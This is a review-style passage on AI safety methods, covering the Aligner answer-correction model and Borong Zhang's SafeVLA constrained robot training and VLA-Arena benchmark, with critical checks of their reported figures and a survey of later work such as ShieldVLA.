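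$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the corrector's adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the corrector gives the revised answer a higher probability. Before this, the corrector practises copying answers unchanged, which teaches it to leave good text alone.

Training the corrector alone also improves the combined system. The chatbot, $\pi$, could reach the same corrected answer through many different first drafts, so the total probability of that answer is at least as large as the probability of getting there through one particular draft. Writing $\pi'$ for the chatbot and corrector together, this means

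$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;-\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)-\log\pi(y_o\mid x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so reducing the corrector's loss lowers a ceiling on the loss of the whole system.

Unlike Safe RLHF, Aligner has no separate measure of harm and sets no limit on it. Its corrector learns from revised answers, and whoever revised them had already weighed helpfulness against harm.

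Ji and colleagues tested correctors of three sizes on 11 chatbots. For the one with 7 billion parameters, the abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, while the results section gives 21.9%. In the detailed results, 68.9% matches the average gain on tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, and 21.9% matches the average helpfulness gain on two sets of safety-related questions. The 21.9% figure is fairer to compare with the 23.8% gain in harmlessness, which comes from the same two sets.

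Chatbots without safety training gained the most. On one set of questions, harmlessness rose by 70.7% for Alpaca-7B but only 4.1% for the largest Llama 2 chatbot, which also became 6.6% less helpful. GPT-4 became 26.9% more harmless and 17.5% more helpful, but slightly less truthful.

Asking a chatbot to criticise and revise its own answer is a simpler alternative to Aligner. The results of comparing the two are mixed, though Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner is better. Self-criticism made GPT-4 26.6% more helpful, a larger gain than Aligner's, but only 15.3% more harmless.

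Aligner's clearest advantage is that it takes fewer resources to train. Ji and colleagues estimate that applying RLHF to a 70-billion-parameter chatbot takes 22.5 times the resources of training the 7-billion-parameter corrector, which can then work with other chatbots too. But a second model has to process every answer, so a busy service could use up much of what it saved in training. Ji and colleagues suggest smaller correctors to reduce this extra processing, and leave longer conversations to future work. Aligner also leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so anyone with direct access to it gets uncorrected answers.

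The corrector can also help retrain a chatbot. Each original answer and its correction form a new preference pair, with the correction as the better answer. Three rounds of this training made Alpaca2-7B both safer and more helpful, whereas the usual procedure made it more helpful but left it unsafe.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) extends the method by correcting one sentence at a time. The corrector copies the chatbot's next sentence if it is good and rewrites it if not.

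## Robots: training and testing models for safe action

In Borong Zhang's two robot papers of 2025, cost again measures physical events such as collisions, as in the simulated tasks of 2023. The agent is now a vision-language-action model (VLA), which has to follow written instructions in places it has never seen. *SafeVLA* trains such a model to stay under a cost limit. *VLA-Arena*, the latest of Zhang's known papers, is a set of tests for existing models.

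### What SafeVLA counts as harm

Zhang and colleagues divide their method into four steps: model the safety requirements, elicit unsafe behaviour, constrain the model during training, and test the result. The first step is a list of events that count as harm:

- Corner: the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a confined space.
- Blind spot: it hits an object that it saw recently but can't see now.
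- Fragile collection: while handling one object, it disturbs others packed closely around it.
- Critical point: it dislodges something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- Dangerous equipment: it touches an item on a list of hazards, which includes gas and handsaws.

The simulator checks for these automatically. To find critical points, it pushes every object with a force of 0.2 newtons, records which ones move, and puts everything back. Each violation adds a cost of 1. If a violation develops over several steps, the robot incurs the cost at the last step.

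The second step is to put the robot in many situations where it could go wrong. Zhang and colleagues used the AI2-THOR simulator with 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 objects. The robot has wheels, an arm and two cameras, and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres or turning its gripper. It has 600 steps to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence.

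In one example on Zhang and colleagues' project page, a robot without safety training had to fetch a bowl. It succeeded, but it also pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered a set of billiard balls and repeatedly rammed a drawer with its arm. A test that measured only task success would have given the robot full marks.

### How the limit enters training

The third step is the Lagrangian method, with its adjustable weight on cost. Zhang and colleagues began with SPOC, a model that had learned from millions of frames of expert demonstrations, and trained it further with the help of OmniSafe. Each update to the model tries to increase

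$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R$ and $C$ estimate how much the update would raise reward and cost, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0.001, so at first almost nothing but the task matters. If it climbs to 4, cost has 80% of the weight and reward 20%. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier does.

Zhang and colleagues based the limit on FLaRe, the previous best method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success without accounting for cost. For each task, they allowed their robot 20% of the average cost of a FLaRe-trained robot. This is convenient for an experiment, but it makes the limit loosest on the tasks where the FLaRe-trained robot was most destructive, and it isn't based on how much damage a household would accept.

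The paper's first version starts with a stricter goal of zero cost in every run, then replaces it with a limit on average cost because reinforcement learning couldn't solve the stricter problem directly. So the objection to average limits applies here too.

The general formula allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, but according to the training details, Zhang and colleagues add the five costs together and use one multiplier for the total. A robot can therefore offset the cost of touching dangerous equipment by bumping into fewer walls.

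### Less cost and slightly more success

The table shows success rates and average cost per run in houses the robots had not seen during training. "Fixed penalty" is a version of FLaRe that subtracts one point of reward for each unit of cost.

| Task | Cost limit | FLaRe | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 2.5 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
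| Pick it up | 1.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 8.7 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This figure is based on the total cost across three tasks, so it mostly reflects the combined task, which has by far the highest costs. The reductions for the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%.

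The other headline figure, a 3.85% gain in task success, is relative. Average success rose from about 78% to 81%, or three percentage points.

The fixed penalty did worse than SafeVLA on every measure, and on the pick-up task it didn't reduce unsafe behavior at all. This supports setting a limit on unsafe behavior instead of a fixed penalty, though Zhang and colleagues seem to have tried only one penalty size, and a better-chosen one might have come closer to SafeVLA's results.

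Safe algorithms gave up a lot of reward in Safety-Gymnasium, but here the safer robot was also more successful, probably because most of the harm also gets in the way of the task. In a breakdown by category, corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and a robot stuck in a corner wastes its 600 steps. When Zhang and colleagues halved the limit on the finding task, success was still 82.2%, the same as FLaRe's. A task in which the safe route is much slower would be a harder test.

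The same breakdown contradicts the paper's statement that safety improved consistently across all five categories. Safety did improve in every category compared with SPOC, the starting model, but compared with FLaRe, the cost from dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. These events are rare and the difference could be chance, but an increase like this can sometimes be expected when all harms share one limit.

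SafeVLA uses all-or-nothing safety costs, a design that Ji, Zhang and their co-authors had criticised in the older Safety Gym. Zhang and colleagues defend it as a simple baseline because severity depends on the setting, and they plan to add severity weights later.

The results for the combined task are also inconsistent. The main table gives SafeVLA's cost as 8.084, within the limit of 8.67, but the table on unfamiliar conditions gives 8.984 for the same test, which is over it. One of the two figures is probably a typing error. The difference would barely change the 83.58%, but the robot stayed within its limit only if the lower figure is correct.

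### Extreme failures and unfamiliar conditions

The fourth step is to test the trained model in difficult conditions, because a robot that can't reach its goal may keep ramming an obstacle until time runs out. In runs where the task was impossible or extremely hard, Zhang and colleagues report an average cost of 71.68 for FLaRe and 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA's costs also looked similar whether it succeeded or failed, whereas FLaRe's were higher when it failed.

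Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated all runs with a cost above 10. This can hardly be true of the combined task under ordinary conditions, where the average cost was at least 8. It doesn't hold under unfamiliar conditions, because the combined task's average cost rose to 15.3 when the researchers changed the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces.

When lighting, colours and materials all changed at once, success on the finding task fell from 86.5% to 81.7% and cost rose from 1.9 to 3.2. On the combined task, cost rose to 12.5. Both of these higher costs exceeded the limits set for training but were still far below FLaRe's in normal conditions, so the robot remained cautious in strange-looking rooms.

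The two methods differed more when the wording of the instructions changed. Replacing words with synonyms raised FLaRe's cost from 12.4 to 41.5, but SafeVLA's only from 1.9 to 2.5. With garbled instructions, SafeVLA succeeded just 30% of the time, but its cost was again about 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the robot would also avoid harms that nobody had listed. They asked GPT-4 to study unsafe runs and propose new categories, which included hitting walls, mishandling electrical appliances and spinning on the spot. SafeVLA's total cost on five such categories was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, they also found that the original five categories already covered at least 95% of the violations in each new one. They present this as evidence that the original list was representative, but it also means the test contained very little new harm.

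### Changes between versions, and the missing robot

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, included only two kinds of cost, damage to the robot and disturbance of objects. Zhang and colleagues posted a revision on 31 May with a new title, ending in "via Constrained Learning", that presents the work as a four-step approach to safety. The five categories of harm come from this revision.

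The main results didn't change. The two original costs add up exactly to the later version's totals, so the revision seems to have reclassified the harm in the main experiment without measuring it again. It also made the claims more precise. The May abstract has an 83.58% "safety improvement", which the latest abstract describes as a reduction in the cumulative cost of violations.

The latest version also includes a demonstration on a real robot, but reports no measurements from it. Zhang and colleagues still list their reliance on simulation as a main limitation. Training on real robots would be difficult because physical trials are expensive and a robot that learns by trial and error can cause damage while it learns, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field.

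### VLA-Arena: 170 tasks at three levels

VLA-Arena, whose equal first authors are Borong Zhang and Jiahao Li, tests models on tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. It measures cost but sets no limit on it. Its 170 tasks are grouped into 11 suites under four headings: safety (75 tasks), extrapolation to new combinations and objects (45), distractors (30), and long-horizon tasks, which string several skills together (20).

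Each suite has three levels of difficulty. The models train only on demonstrations from the easiest level, so the other two measure how well they handle something new. At any level, a tester can change up to four words in an instruction, turning "pick up the apple and put it on the bowl" into "select the eating apple and set it on the vessel". The tester can also disturb the images in four grades, which successively add altered lighting, new object colours, a shifted camera and visual noise.

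The researchers write the tasks in CBDDL, their extension of an existing language for describing household activities. The older language specifies how a scene starts and what counts as success. CBDDL adds moving objects and a separate block for costs, which can penalize the robot for bringing its gripper within four centimetres of a candle, pressing an apple with more than eight newtons of force or letting a teapot fall. Most violations add a cost of 1 for every step they last, while those checked at the end of a run, such as a fall, add 10.

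As in Safety-Gymnasium, a person still has to think of each cost. The scale is also odd in places, since dropping a teapot incurs the same cost as touching a forbidden object for ten steps.

### One safety task through the three levels

In the static obstacles suite, the instruction stays the same at every level, for example to put an apple on a plate. The table is clear at the first level, and there are one or two fragile objects in the way at the next two. The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues publish with the software gives these success rates and average costs:

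| Model | No obstacle | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100%, cost 0 | 60%, cost 8.2 | 0%, cost 38.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100%, cost 0 | 20%, cost 45.4 | 20%, cost 49.0 |
| π0 | 98%, cost 0 | 74%, cost 8.0 | 32%, cost 28.1 |
| π0-FAST | 100%, cost 0 | 40%, cost 56.0 | 20%, cost 6.8 |
| UniVLA | 84%, cost 0 | 42%, cost 9.7 | 18%, cost 60.6 |
| SmolVLA | 14%, cost 0 | 0%, cost 8.8 | 0%, cost 2.6 |

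A single mug or bottle sharply reduced most models' success. SmolVLA hardly managed the task even on an empty table, so the low costs at the bottom of the results table don't indicate caution.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models neglect safety constraints and that there is a trade-off between safety and success. The trade-off has less support than the neglect, because with one obstacle, π0 had both the highest success rate and the lowest cost.

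One of their examples of the trade-off is UniVLA, which succeeded 54% of the time at moving full containers but had a cost of 16.4. The costs in that suite look unreliable. With half-filled containers, each of the six models has a cost exactly ten times its success rate. OpenVLA, for example, has a success rate of 66% and a cost of 6.6, and SmolVLA has 18% and 1.8. A violation at the end of a run adds 10 to the cost, so this pattern would appear if every successful run incurred one violation and no failed run did. But a run is supposed to count as a success only if the contents stay in the container. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the program assigns the cost, which would produce a trade-off by itself.

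### Memorised movements

The evidence for memorisation is stronger. All six models succeeded at 62% to 92% of the single skills in the long-horizon suite. When a task combined two of those skills, π0 succeeded 2% of the time and the others never did. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 100% to zero when a few similar-looking objects appeared near the target.

Most rewordings made little difference to the models. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models were replaying familiar movements without relying much on the phrasing than that they understood the new words. The models do use the instructions to some extent, since on the easiest tasks a missing or wrong instruction reduced the test model's success by 52% to 64%. On LIBERO, an older benchmark, the reduction was only 28%, so a model can do well there by relying largely on the scene. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in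 *LIBERO-Plus*, similarly warn that models with success rates above 95% on robot benchmarks may still be fragile.

VLA-Arena tests only whether models act safely without being trained to, and they mostly don't. The models learned by copying demonstrations, and the demonstrations for the obstacle suite used tables with no obstacles. The training included no information about costs and didn't teach the models to avoid any, so the results don't show whether they could learn to act safely.

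One experiment suggests that they could learn some of it. Adding demonstrations with one obstacle raised π0's success rate at that level from 36% to 90%. With two obstacles, the rate rose only from 38% to 40%, so the training didn't help much beyond the situations demonstrated.

SafeVLA isn't among the six models. It would need adapting first, since it controls a wheeled robot through a fixed set of actions. Its absence leaves open whether Zhang's training method would do well on Zhang's benchmark.

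### The conference version

Zhang and colleagues repeat the findings on memorisation and safety in their ICML 2026 abstract, and add that the models' visual perception is superficial. They also report that models change rank between levels, which they take as a sign that each level measures something different.

The rankings change a lot. On the suite with unfamiliar objects, UniVLA scored 34% at the easiest level and 76% at the next, where it came first. But a higher score at a supposedly harder level could also mean that the levels aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. In the hazard avoidance suite, three of the six models did better at the hardest level than at the middle one.

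The conference version may also include the real-robot measurements that SafeVLA lacks. According to an apparently machine-written online summary of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, real Franka robot arms succeeded in 60% of tests at the easiest level and 3.3% at the hardest, while safety violations rose from none in ten runs to four in ten. If the summary is accurate, the decline seen in simulation also occurs on real robots, though ten runs is a very small sample.

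### What later researchers changed

Other groups have started using both papers. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the gap between task success and safety, cites both. *LoopVLA* (2026) uses VLA-Arena to test a new model, but trains and evaluates it only on the easiest level. This leaves out most of what the benchmark is meant to test, since models can score well on that level and still fail badly on the others.

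*VLSA* (2025) criticizes training like SafeVLA's for making safety a soft goal, with nothing to check the robot's actions against firm boundaries while it is running. It proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints without retraining the model. The criticism is slightly unfair in treating SafeVLA's method as a penalty on reward, because the multiplier adjusts until the average meets a set limit. But it is right that the robot has only its training to rely on while running.

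*SafeDojo* (2026) points out that SafeVLA doesn't predict the future costs of an action during training. SafeDojo predicts them with a world model that generates video of what would happen next. SafeDreamer, which Zhang co-wrote in 2023, used a similar idea, but SafeVLA went back to the simpler Lagrangian method.

*ShieldVLA* (September 2026) is the most direct challenge so far. Its training method uses camera images to estimate whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. Training optimizes only for the task inside that region and focuses on recovery near the edge, so it never has to weigh reward against safety cost. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

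Like *VLM-SAFE*, ShieldVLA judges safety with a vision-language model instead of hand-written cost labels. The model scores what the camera shows against a written rubric, so what counts as harm also depends on what the rubric includes.
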